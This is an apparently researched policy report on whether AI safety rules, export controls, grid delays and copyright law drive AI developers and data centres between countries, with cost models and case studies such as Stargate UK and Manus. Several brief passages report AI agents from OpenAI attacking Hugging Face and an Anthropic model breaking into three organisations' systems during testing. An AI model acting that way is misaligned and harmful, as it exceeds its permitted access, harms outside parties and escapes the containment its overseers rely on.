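The usual cause of delay in building a data centre is the wait for a grid connection. This can take up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and five to seven in Britain. The usual American wait is one to three years, though Northern Virginia's is as long as Germany's. Many American developers also avoid the queue by generating their own power with gas turbines, which can bring a site into operation a year or more sooner. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, got its first permit for turbines within two weeks of applying. The German grid backlog has reportedly diverted some developers to Belgium.

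How the factors rank depends partly on how large a change one assumes. British industrial electricity costs more than four times as much as American, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). In the model, each additional 100 per cent of the American price adds $441 million, so paying four times the price would add about $1.3 billion. Britain's extra ten months of building time would add only about $450 million, so the price of power may well matter more than speed there.

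The model shows which sites should be most profitable, but companies don't always build there. It also leaves out early planning and the search for land, because these are hard to measure consistently.

### Money, neighbours and data laws

A subsidy can be worth as much to a data centre operator as opening sooner. India has offered foreign operators a 20-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate could save an eligible 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars. Opening a year earlier is worth about the same. The EU has promised to support up to five very large sites, but more than a year after it announced the programme, nobody had started building one.

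How a company raises money also affects where it can build. A company that pays for a data centre out of its own profits can survive a slow grid connection, but one that has borrowed pays interest while it waits, and its lenders may renegotiate or pull out. The borrower therefore has more reason to avoid a country with slow or unpredictable approvals, even if the site would eventually be profitable.

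Local opposition has become a serious obstacle. IBTimes UK's *Residents Say OpenAI's $20B Data Centre Was Planned in Secret Meetings* (2026) reports that three residents of Effingham County, Georgia, are suing over a $20 billion data centre that OpenAI plans there, alleging that officials advanced it without enough public scrutiny. Stan (2026) reports in *Council backed Devon AI datacentre before it went public* that residents of Devon, in south-west England, are fighting a £13.8 billion project. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centres.

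American developers have coped by choosing friendlier states, a practice Phillips-Robins and colleagues call "jurisdictional arbitrage". So AI companies choose jurisdictions for their lighter rules, at least within the United States, but those rules cover land, power and pollution rather than AI safety.

Strict privacy and data-sovereignty laws can attract data centres, though mostly ones that serve local customers. If a country requires its hospitals' or banks' data to stay within its borders, a company that wants their business needs computing capacity there.

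### Why training can go almost anywhere

A company can train a model thousands of kilometres from the people who will use it, because no customer is waiting for an answer during a training run. The chips do need very fast connections to one another. The finished model is a set of files, which the company can copy to data centres closer to its customers.

Companies have less freedom in where they run a service that answers customers, because distance adds delay, though usually not much. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between London and a data centre 8,000 kilometres away takes at least 80 milliseconds. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot to write a paragraph won't notice that, but it might matter for a factory robot or live translation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think this delay matters little for most AI use today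 but expect it to matter more as delay-sensitive services grow.

Training is therefore the part of the business that could most easily move if safety rules made a place unattractive, though a developer that sells in Europe would still be subject to the EU's AI Act. Copyright liability can depend much more on where training happens. In 2025 Getty Images dropped its claim that the developer Stability AI had infringed copyright by training on Getty's pictures, because Getty lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

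### How much could a safety rule matter?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues left AI safety rules out of their model. Its figures still give an idea of how costly a rule would have to be to affect where compute is built, though the omission doesn't prove that safety rules have no effect. In their advice to governments, they favour common rules on testing and transparency so that differing requirements don't delay new products.

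If there is a 10 per cent chance that a regulator will keep a new 100 MW site idle for a year, the expected loss is about $54 million, slightly less than the cost of a hot climate. That wouldn't outweigh a large difference in power prices or building time, but it could tip a close decision. In the model, Finland, Canada and India are all within about 5.5 per cent of the United States, and some of the gaps between them may be small.

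Most safety laws also place their duties on the developer, not the data center. California's SB 53 still applies to a San Francisco company that trains its models in Texas. Quicker approvals and a faster grid connection better explain why Californian developers build there than a wish to escape California's safety law. The data center in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53.

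### Chip export rules and the Gulf

Uncertainty about security policy, specifically export controls, has affected where AI compute is built much more directly than uncertainty about safety regulation has. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the US government controls which countries can receive them.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. Close allies could import chips fairly freely, China and a few other countries could get almost none, and most of the world, including the Gulf states, faced limits. Large American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build abroad if they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States and put no more than 7 per cent in any one country that was not a close ally.

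On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. On 15 May, President Trump attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi of a planned 5-gigawatt (GW) AI campus, which the Emirati company G42 would build and several American companies would help run. OpenAI's planned share, Stargate UAE, is 1 GW. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain announced plans for up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years.

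The order of events suggests that leniency, rather than certainty, made these projects possible. The old rule set strict but published limits, while the new policy offered the prospect of many more chips but made companies wait for individual licences. G42 and Humain waited until November 2025 for approval to receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. At 2 to 4 kilowatts a chip, each company's full allocation would use 70 to 140 MW, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and its partners planned for Stargate UAE alone.

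Uncertainty about American export rules gives companies a reason to build in the United States, where they need no export licence. It should therefore have kept investment in America, contrary to the usual warning that regulatory uncertainty drives investment away.

War has since given the Gulf projects another reason to fall behind schedule, so it will be hard to say how much of any delay is due to export licences. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, damaged another in Bahrain, and threatened Stargate UAE. By one estimate, the price of insuring $100 million of property in the Gulf against war rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre in the UAE would be worth 3.5 per cent more than an American one in peacetime, but 7.8 per cent less if a long war delayed construction by a year and raised other costs.

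American policy towards China has changed even more often. In April 2025, the US government began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In July it said it would grant them. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Chinese chipmakers can't easily replace Nvidia's supply. The largest, Huawei, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

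The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Chinese developers Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia chips. This is good evidence that developers will train abroad when a government's rule makes it worthwhile. But the shortage of good chips in China is a more likely reason for the move than the repeated changes in policy, and a stable ban would also have caused that shortage.

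A safety law could affect location in a similar way if it required a licence for each large training site, but the laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU don't require one.

### Stargate UK

OpenAI had committed to very little in Stargate UK before it paused the project, although the pause at first looks like a case of regulation driving away compute. OpenAI announced the project with Nvidia and the British data centre company Nscale in September 2025, during Trump's state visit, with the main site planned for Cobalt Park, near Newcastle. OpenAI said it would "explore" taking up to 8,000 chips in early 2026 and might later increase that to 31,000.

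On 9 April 2026, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a data center project. It said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). British electricity prices make the concern about energy plausible, but OpenAI didn't say which regulation it meant, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs*.

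Most reports assumed that OpenAI meant copyright. The British government had wanted to let developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner objected. After protests from musicians and other artists, it backed away from this plan in March 2026 without settling on another, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK*. A developer deciding whether to train a model in Britain would have good reason to wait.

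Stargate UK was mainly meant to run OpenAI's models for British public services, banks and other customers that wanted their data to stay in the country. It would have started with 8,000 chips, compared with the estimated 100,000 that OpenAI had running in Abilene by the end of 2025, so it was an unlikely place for a frontier training run. If Britain adopted a copyright rule for every model sold there, the rule would apply wherever the model was trained.

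OpenAI also had financial reasons to pause, as it was cutting its spending plans before an expected stock market listing. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, told Computer Weekly that the company might also be using the pause to press for more support and clearer policy. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory explanation "laughable", since companies faced similar copyright problems elsewhere in Europe.

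It is unclear how much of a project there was to pause. When OpenAI announced the pause, nobody had applied for planning permission for a new data centre at Cobalt Park. In July, the Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently never visited the site before the announcement (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). Official records showed no meeting between the local authorities and either OpenAI or Nscale (凤凰网, 2026, *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址*, a Chinese account of the same investigation). People involved told the Guardian that the government had hurried the companies into a deal so that it would have something to announce during Trump's visit. When the newspaper asked OpenAI whether it had been to the site, the company repeated its April statement.

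Stargate UK is at most a case of delay. OpenAI named no other country that would get the chips, and it can hardly have diverted an investment it had never firmly decided to make. It also didn't mention safety rules when it explained the pause. Britain's promised AI bill still hadn't appeared, and Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer arguing for a broad AI law, said it would give data centre builders the clarity they needed.

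OpenAI's next decision about the project could show more clearly whether regulation held it back. Reviving it once Britain settles its copyright law, while electricity stays expensive, would suggest that regulation was a real obstacle. If OpenAI instead revives it after the government offers cheaper power, the mention of regulation will look more like lobbying.

### Microsoft and the Essex data centre

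Six months after OpenAI's pause, Microsoft withdrew from a different Nscale project, in Loughton, Essex, for a much clearer reason. Nscale had planned to open a 50 MW data centre there in early 2027, with Microsoft as the main customer. Grid officials then told Nscale they didn't expect to supply power to the site until the 2030s (Patrizio, 2026, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*). Microsoft was the only customer Nscale had publicly announced for the site (Collins, 2026, *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*).

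The delay in this case came from the grid, so we don't have to rely on the company's own account of its motives. Microsoft said its decision concerned "a single site" and that it would keep working with Nscale. Britain's copyright and AI laws are the same in Essex as in the rest of England, so they wouldn't explain why Microsoft rejected this site. As a customer, Microsoft could leave more easily than Nscale, which still hopes to build there and is looking for another source of power.

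The Essex case shows that a slow grid can stop a project in a country with few AI safety rules, but not that safety rules have no effect. A company that can't get electricity for years will leave whatever the law says, so the case doesn't show how the company would have weighed the law if power had been available. To learn that, researchers would need to compare sites with similar power costs and opening dates but different safety rules. Finland and Canada might be a good place to start, since they rank third and fourth in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model and only Finland is in the EU.

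## Have AI companies moved, or withheld products, because of safety rules?

No frontier developer appears to have moved its headquarters or laboratories because of an AI safety rule, although several have warned that companies would leave. Developers have delayed or withheld products in the EU, but mostly because of privacy and competition law. The best-documented relocation of an AI company, Manus's move from China to Singapore, had more to do with American rules on investment than with safety rules.

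### California's warnings

California's legislature debated SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in the summer of 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The start-up investor Y Combinator and more than 130 founders complained about the bill's "vague language", which they said could "kill California tech".

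On 21 August, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, but didn't say that OpenAI itself would go. It also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that others might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. Incorporating elsewhere would not have exempted a company, because the bill covered every company doing business in the state. According to Longterm Wiki, Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, made this point in reply. OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate frontier AI instead, to give developers "clarity and certainty". A state law can be clear too, so OpenAI seems to have objected mainly to California writing the rules.

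Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 became law, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. The governor vetoed the bill, and the best open models now come from China anyway. If he had signed it, many people would have blamed the law for China's lead.

Wiener pointed out that technology companies had also predicted an exodus when California passed a privacy law in 2018, and that it never happened. This is a good reason to discount such warnings, but it is weaker evidence about rules that companies could escape by moving. The privacy law protects Californian consumers wherever a company has its offices, so leaving wouldn't have freed any company from it.

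In July 2024, Elon Musk said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and the social network X from California to Texas, and blamed a California law on schools and gender identity. In August he publicly supported SB 1047.

### After California's law passed

OpenAI also lobbied against SB 53, the milder law that followed. In its August 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, the company asked for rules that were "clear and consistent nationwide". Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September.

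Earlier that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California. They worried that state officials might block the company's planned restructuring, not that the state would regulate its models. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. On 28 October, the state's attorney general announced that he wouldn't oppose the restructuring and that OpenAI had promised to stay in California. OpenAI made that promise a month after SB 53 passed, so it probably didn't expect the law to make the state unworkable.

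Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to make the law stricter. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet tougher cybersecurity standards. OpenAI's own models had attacked Hugging Face a month earlier, so the company had a reputation to repair. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could also form a "moat" against smaller competitors.

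SB 53 did not drive OpenAI out of California, even though OpenAI was one of the companies that had warned most loudly about state regulation. The law may still have had an effect, because a company can keep its headquarters in San Francisco and put its next 500 researchers in New York or London. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether developers did this after September 2025.

### OpenAI and the EU

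In London on 24 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known threat to leave the EU. He said that OpenAI would try to comply with the draft AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

That September, OpenAI announced an office in Dublin, and later added others in Paris and Munich. In July 2025 it said it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A month later, in its letter to California's governor, it proposed that the state accept a developer's commitment to that code in place of California's own requirements.

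Altman may have been bluffing, but the law also changed after he spoke. OpenAI had lobbied the EU not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and the final Act set separate duties for them. So we can't tell what the company would have done under the draft he objected to.

### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have more often withheld products from the EU than moved anything out of it. The table shows some of the best-known cases.

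| Product | First launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Main legal reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that accept images | September 2024 | Licence excluded developers based in the EU | Privacy |
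| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | None given |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, after all of these launches. A company might still have delayed a product to prepare for those duties. Sora is the most likely example because OpenAI gave no detailed reason for the delay, but Sora also came late to Britain and Switzerland, where the Act doesn't apply.

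Google postponed Bard after Ireland's privacy regulator said the company hadn't given it enough information. Apple blamed its delay in the EU on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest technology companies to open some of their products to rivals. Apple was fighting the European Commission over the law at the time, so it had a reason to let the law inconvenience its European customers.

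Meta's case best separates the effect of uncertainty from that of strictness. In July 2024 the company said it would keep its new image-reading models out of the EU because the regulatory environment there was "unpredictable". In particular, it was unsure whether the GDPR allowed it to train models on Europeans' posts. It still planned to release the models in Britain, which had kept a nearly identical privacy law after Brexit, because it found the British regulator's position clearer. If that account is right, Meta treated two jurisdictions with almost the same written rule differently because one was more predictable.

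This account comes from Meta, though, and the company may have expected EU enforcement to be stricter as well as less predictable. European privacy regulators issued a joint opinion on AI models in December 2024, and Meta launched its assistant in the EU three months later. That timing is consistent with uncertainty having caused the delay. But when Meta released its next generation of models in April 2025, the licence again excluded developers based in the EU.

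None of these companies moved a laboratory because of the delay. Meta kept its AI research centre in Paris while European developers were barred from using its newest models. Moving its French researchers to California wouldn't have exempted those models from EU law.

### Manus and the road to Singapore

Manus is the best-documented case of an AI company leaving a jurisdiction. It sells an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research with little supervision. Chinese engineers developed the agent in Beijing and released it in March 2025. The agent ran on other companies' models, so Manus wasn't a frontier developer in the sense used here.

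The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows* describes how the AI company Manus left China. A few weeks after Manus's launch, the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. The US Treasury then began to ask about Manus's Chinese links, because American rules in force since January 2025 restrict investment in Chinese AI companies. By the summer, Manus had closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion.

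Many Chinese start-ups have made similar moves, often called "Singapore-washing". According to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), a law firm's analysis, American funds require start-ups to move key staff abroad, close their Chinese operations and sometimes stop serving Chinese customers, because the funds' own investors worry about exposure to China. Free Malaysia Today's *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) reports that companies also leave to reach larger capital markets and escape fierce competition at home.

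AI safety regulation therefore had little or nothing to do with Manus's move. Uncertainty may have played a small part, since lawyers argued that the American rules didn't cover the investment because Manus's parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands and stored its data outside China. But a clear ban on investing in Chinese AI companies would have given Manus at least as much reason to leave.

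### How China responded

Manus's move to Singapore replaced one uncertainty with another. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would review the company's sale to Meta. Officials were also considering whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*. China's list of controlled technologies didn't specifically cover language models or agents, so Manus couldn't have got a definite answer from the list.

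On 27 April, China's main economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo the sale. It issued its decision in one sentence, under a power to review foreign investments that affect national security. Morgan Lewis concludes that the agency looked at where engineers had developed the technology, not at where the company was now legally based. Meta complied, probably because Chinese advertisers provide a good deal of its revenue, as the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada suggests.

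China then closed the route more formally, with rules in force since July 2026 that forbid companies to transfer restricted technology by sending technical staff abroad without approval. On 16 October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. They would also exempt technology that a company has already published.

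According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the draft would restrict a large model's core technology if training took at least 10^26 operations, the model had at least 2 trillion parameters (the internal numbers set by training), or it ranked among the ten best in the world. The last test is hard to plan for because a developer can't know in advance how its competitors' models will perform. A company could avoid the controls by publishing its model, without having to move. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would be covered because it is unpublished and above the size limit, but the published versions of Alibaba's largest model wouldn't be.

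The commerce ministry justified part of the plan on safety grounds, as a way to stop the spread of systems that can write and modify malicious software. But the controls would make relocation harder whatever their purpose. A draft rule against leaving normally gives companies a reason to leave before it takes effect, but China left little time for that by making exporters register certain transfers from the day it published the draft. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading developers, had completed the new registration within a week, according to 上游新闻's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a republished article from a state media account.

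Manus has partly reversed its move. In June 2026 it was reportedly considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong stock market listing. It became independent again in August and raised more than $500 million in October, in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

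In early 2026, the American government made Anthropic's position in the United States less secure in a dispute over the government's demand for fewer restrictions on AI. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that this could have remained an ordinary contract dispute, since a buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, and the Pentagon did sign with OpenAI. But the government also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

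British officials saw the dispute as an opportunity. City AM reported in *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* that they had drawn up proposals for Anthropic to expand its London office and list its shares in London as well as New York, and planned to present them to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, during a visit in late May. Anthropic already had about 200 employees in Britain, AI News reported, so a larger office there wouldn't by itself show that the dispute had diverted investment.

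Moving abroad probably wouldn't have helped Anthropic. The designation concerned its place in the Pentagon's supply chain, and a company that moved its headquarters abroad would be unlikely to look like a safer supplier. Anthropic went to court instead. In August a court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September a federal appeals court upheld this one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

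The June 2026 order that kept foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model was closer to a safety measure. It would also have made a foreign laboratory less attractive, because British researchers in London, for example, couldn't have worked on the model.

### What companies say in surveys

The law firm Dentons surveyed 450 business leaders in Britain, Ireland and the Middle East. Startups Magazine's *AI investment trapped by regulatory uncertainty* reports that 69 per cent of them were delaying important AI investment decisions because they expected more regulation, and 73 per cent worried about inconsistent rules.

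These leaders run companies that use AI, and their decisions have little in common with a frontier developer's. A retailer that waits a year to buy a customer service chatbot loses little and will probably get a better and cheaper one, but a frontier developer that is delayed a year could lose its lead. The retailer also faces different rules, mainly privacy, discrimination and consumer law.

The survey also doesn't separate uncertainty from strictness. Someone who delays because of "an expected increase in regulation" may be quite sure that stricter rules are coming. The reported questions didn't cover whether the investment would go to another country. And 63 per cent of those surveyed had no formal plan for AI, which suggests that some had other reasons to hold back and cited regulation because it was a respectable reason to give.

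Most companies expected to spend much more on AI in three years' time than in the next twelve months, and Paul Jarvis, Dentons' regional chief executive, inferred from this that they were pausing for years. But companies investing steadily in AI would also expect to spend more later if they thought it would become more useful. Dentons advises companies on AI regulation, so it benefits if clients see the rules as a serious problem that good advice can solve.

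In December 2022, the German initiative appliedAI and its partners published a survey of 113 AI start-ups in the EU. About 16 per cent said they were considering either giving up AI development or moving out of the EU because of the proposed AI Act. That figure combines two very different responses, and considering a move doesn't commit a start-up to making one. Start-ups can also move more easily than a large developer, as Manus showed.

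### Would developers go where rules are clear and light?

There is a reasonable case that AI companies would move because of safety rules. A training run can take place almost anywhere, AI researchers already change countries for work, and governments compete to attract them. Manus left China within months of its launch. A country that offered cheap power, chips and a short, settled set of rules might hope to attract AI developers as Texas attracted wind farms.

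The main reply is that a developer depends on people, money and customers that are hard to move. Suppose that leaving California would save a developer $50 million a year in compliance costs, the rough estimate given earlier for a very large company. If one in ten of its 2,000 researchers refused to move and each cost $1 million to replace, it would lose $200 million, or four years' savings, before paying for new offices. It would also save very little unless it gave up its Californian customers.

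This reply is stronger for existing companies than for new ones. A founder with five colleagues has few local ties yet, and even an established developer can choose a different city for each new office. A place can also lose some of its share of frontier development without any company leaving, and a count of relocations would not show that loss. If American safety rules made it much harder to train frontier models, American cloud companies might offer their customers Chinese models instead, and more of the world's frontier development would then take place in China.

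*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that investment flows towards regulated markets. That is true of the world as a whole, but rich countries tend to have both more regulation and more investment, so the pattern doesn't show that the regulation attracted the investment.

Companies that lobby against a bill also have a reason to overstate how easily they could move. If a company later stays, nobody can prove it was bluffing, because the legislature may have changed the bill in response. Politicians who want to attract AI companies also have a reason to believe these warnings, or at least to repeat them.

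There is no obvious example so far of a frontier AI developer choosing a place with clear, demanding rules over one with vague, light rules. Without such an example, we can't tell whether clear rules attract developers even when they are demanding.

### A study that could settle it

Researchers could learn more from unexpected decisions on state safety bills than from company statements. They could compare developers' job advertisements, office leases and compute contracts in the state before and after such a decision, and check whether the same developers did more in other places. A fall in the state matched by a rise elsewhere would suggest that developers had moved work rather than delayed it.

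A surprise veto and a surprise passage would together separate uncertainty from strictness. Suppose a bill would cost a developer $20 million a year and has an even chance of becoming law. A veto lowers the expected cost from 10 to 0, and passage raises it from 10 to 20, but either removes the uncertainty about whether the bill will pass. Let *u* be the effect on hiring of removing that uncertainty, and *c* the effect of a $10 million fall in expected cost. Then:

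- after a veto, hiring changes by *u* + *c*
- after passage, hiring changes by *u* − *c*

If hiring rose by 6 per cent after a veto and fell by 2 per cent after passage, *u* would be 2 and *c* would be 4. Uncertainty would have held back some hiring, but the expected cost would have held back twice as much. If only uncertainty mattered, hiring would rise by the same amount in both cases.

The calculation needs two bills of similar strictness, which California hasn't had recently. The governor hadn't said what he would do about SB 1047, so his veto was news, but SB 53 was much milder and its signing surprised fewer people. Researchers could look for close votes in other states and use earlier forecasts to measure how surprising each result was. They would also have to account for the uncertainty that remains after a vote, since a vetoed bill can return the next year and a new law may be unclear.

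To estimate what would have happened without SB 53, researchers could compare large AI developers with smaller AI companies in the same city, because the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Within a large developer, they could compare jobs in model training with jobs in sales, which the law hardly affects.

The hardest problem is that there are only five to ten frontier developers, so a single large lease could decide a study's result. Job advertisements are more numerous and respond within weeks, but each company's advertisements reflect the same few management decisions, so they aren't independent observations. Compute contracts are the most relevant evidence and the hardest to get. Publicly traded cloud companies disclose some of their largest deals, but often don't disclose where the chips will be. Regulators could ask developers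 in confidence for the chips' locations and the contracts' signing dates, and let researchers study them. This would also show whether companies that warned they might leave had already signed leases to stay.

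## Would moving development abroad weaken oversight?

A developer that moves a training run abroad but still sells its model in the EU remains subject to the EU's AI Act. A move would weaken oversight most for models that a company uses only internally, because laws that apply to sales don't clearly cover them.

### How a law reaches a developer

To regulate a developer, a government needs some connection to it, such as the sale of the developer's model in its market. The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change this wording. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model offered as a download or through a cloud service counts as on the market. A foreign company must also generally appoint a representative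 in the EU before it starts selling.

A government can also regulate what a company does abroad if the company is legally based in its country. In their 2025 article *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the American CLOUD Act as an example. A court had ruled that Microsoft didn't have to turn over emails it stored in Europe to the FBI. Congress responded in 2018 by requiring companies based in the United States to hand over data wherever they keep it. A safety law could similarly require a company to disclose tests it had run abroad.

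A developer that moves its work abroad could also remain subject to the AI Act through its staff in the EU. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product built around a model, and it covers systems that a company supplies "for own use in the Union". *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) suggests that this could include an internal system that a developer makes available to employees in its European offices.

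The country that hosts a data centre can inspect or seize it. A data centre's location can also determine which copyright law applies. Lancieri and colleagues describe how Google scanned books in the United States, where the law allowed it, and then offered Google Books to Europeans without becoming liable under EU copyright law. The United States can also attach conditions to exports of advanced chips, which gives it some control over data centres in other countries.

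Writing a law that covers a foreign company is easier than making the company obey it. To enforce the law, a government needs something it can take away or block, such as the company's sales, an office or a supply of chips.

### One developer and several moves

Suppose a developer has its legal seat and most of its researchers in San Francisco and a small office in Paris. It trains its models on American chips in the United Arab Emirates and sells the models in the EU. The table shows what oversight the developer would escape by changing one of these arrangements at a time.

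| Change | What it might escape | What would still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Trains in Malaysia instead | Emirati control of the site | The AI Act, Californian law and American chip rules |
| Moves its legal seat to Singapore | American powers that depend on where a company is based | The AI Act and chip rules, and probably Californian law while its researchers stay there |
| Closes the Paris office | A possible EU claim over systems its Paris staff use | The AI Act, for the models it sells |
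| Stops selling in the EU | The AI Act's duties for models on the market | Californian law, and the possible claim over systems used in Paris |
| Buys chips from another country | American chip rules | The AI Act and Californian law |

Moving the training run abroad, which companies often warn about, changes oversight the least. Even if a developer gave up its European customers, an office in Paris might keep some of its systems under the EU's AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* found little documented avoidance of the Act by 2025, but the law was so new that companies had had little time to try.

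Staff may come to tie developers less closely to one jurisdiction. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice*, a short opinion piece, argues that headquarters, managers and shareholders tie companies to particular places, but that AI agents could do more of the work and move between data centres. A developer that needed few researchers would find it easier to leave California.

### Why one market's rules can spread

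A law can also affect products sold outside the territory it covers. After the EU required a common charging socket, Apple put it on new iPhones everywhere. Scholars call this the Brussels effect.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) argue in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that a company is more likely to sell one EU-compliant product worldwide if the EU market is too large to abandon, if customers will still buy the product when compliance raises its price or makes it less useful, and if a second version would be expensive to make.

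Suppose a developer has $2 billion in sales in the EU and $8 billion elsewhere. Selling the compliant version everywhere would reduce its sales outside the EU, while making two versions would raise its costs. The table shows what it would have left under each choice, in billions of dollars.

| Sales lost elsewhere | Cost of a second version | One compliant version | Two versions | Leaves the EU |
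|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 9.0 | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |

An EU rule spreads to other countries only when companies follow it everywhere instead of making a separate version for Europe. For frontier AI, rules about how a developer trains and tests a model are the most likely to spread, because training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive. Rules requiring labels and content filters are less likely to spread, since a company can switch these on for European users alone.

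Siegmann and Anderljung expected some spread to general-purpose models, but the draft they were writing about didn't yet contain rules for such models. Lancieri and colleagues are more doubtful. They point out that no government cared much about keeping Apple's old charging port, whereas governments regard AI as too important to let another country set the rules.

Unsettled rules should also weaken the Brussels effect, because a developer can't design one compliant product without knowing what the rules require. It may launch elsewhere first, as Meta did.

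### Models that nobody sells

Developers often use a model for months before releasing it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months. Developers can use unreleased models to write software, run experiments and help train the next model.

Pistillo also points out that a developer can keep a model for its own use permanently and never sell it. Doing this with a model it thought too dangerous to release would keep the model away from the public, but it wouldn't remove the danger of an accident inside the company. For example, OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

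It is unclear whether the AI Act covers models like these. The European Commission says a company can place a model on the market without selling it, if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that helps run a company's chatbot service might qualify, but one that only designs experiments might not. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

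California's law is clearer. SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own use of frontier models.

The location of the company and its researchers matters much more for an internal model. Suppose a San Francisco developer moved its headquarters and the team using its strongest unreleased model to London. It would lose no customers for that model, Britain has no binding law for frontier models, and California would find it harder to enforce its own law. If uncertainty about American rules had prompted the move, that uncertainty would have weakened oversight, as people worry it might. There is no public sign that any developer has done this.

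### The EU's first test of its reach

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI, over the attack on Hugging Face, and of Anthropic, over a model that got into the systems of three other organisations during tests. The cases raise the question of whether the AI Act covers accidents during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) describes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation, how they monitor the use of their models, and whether they test models in environments the models can't break out of.

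Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

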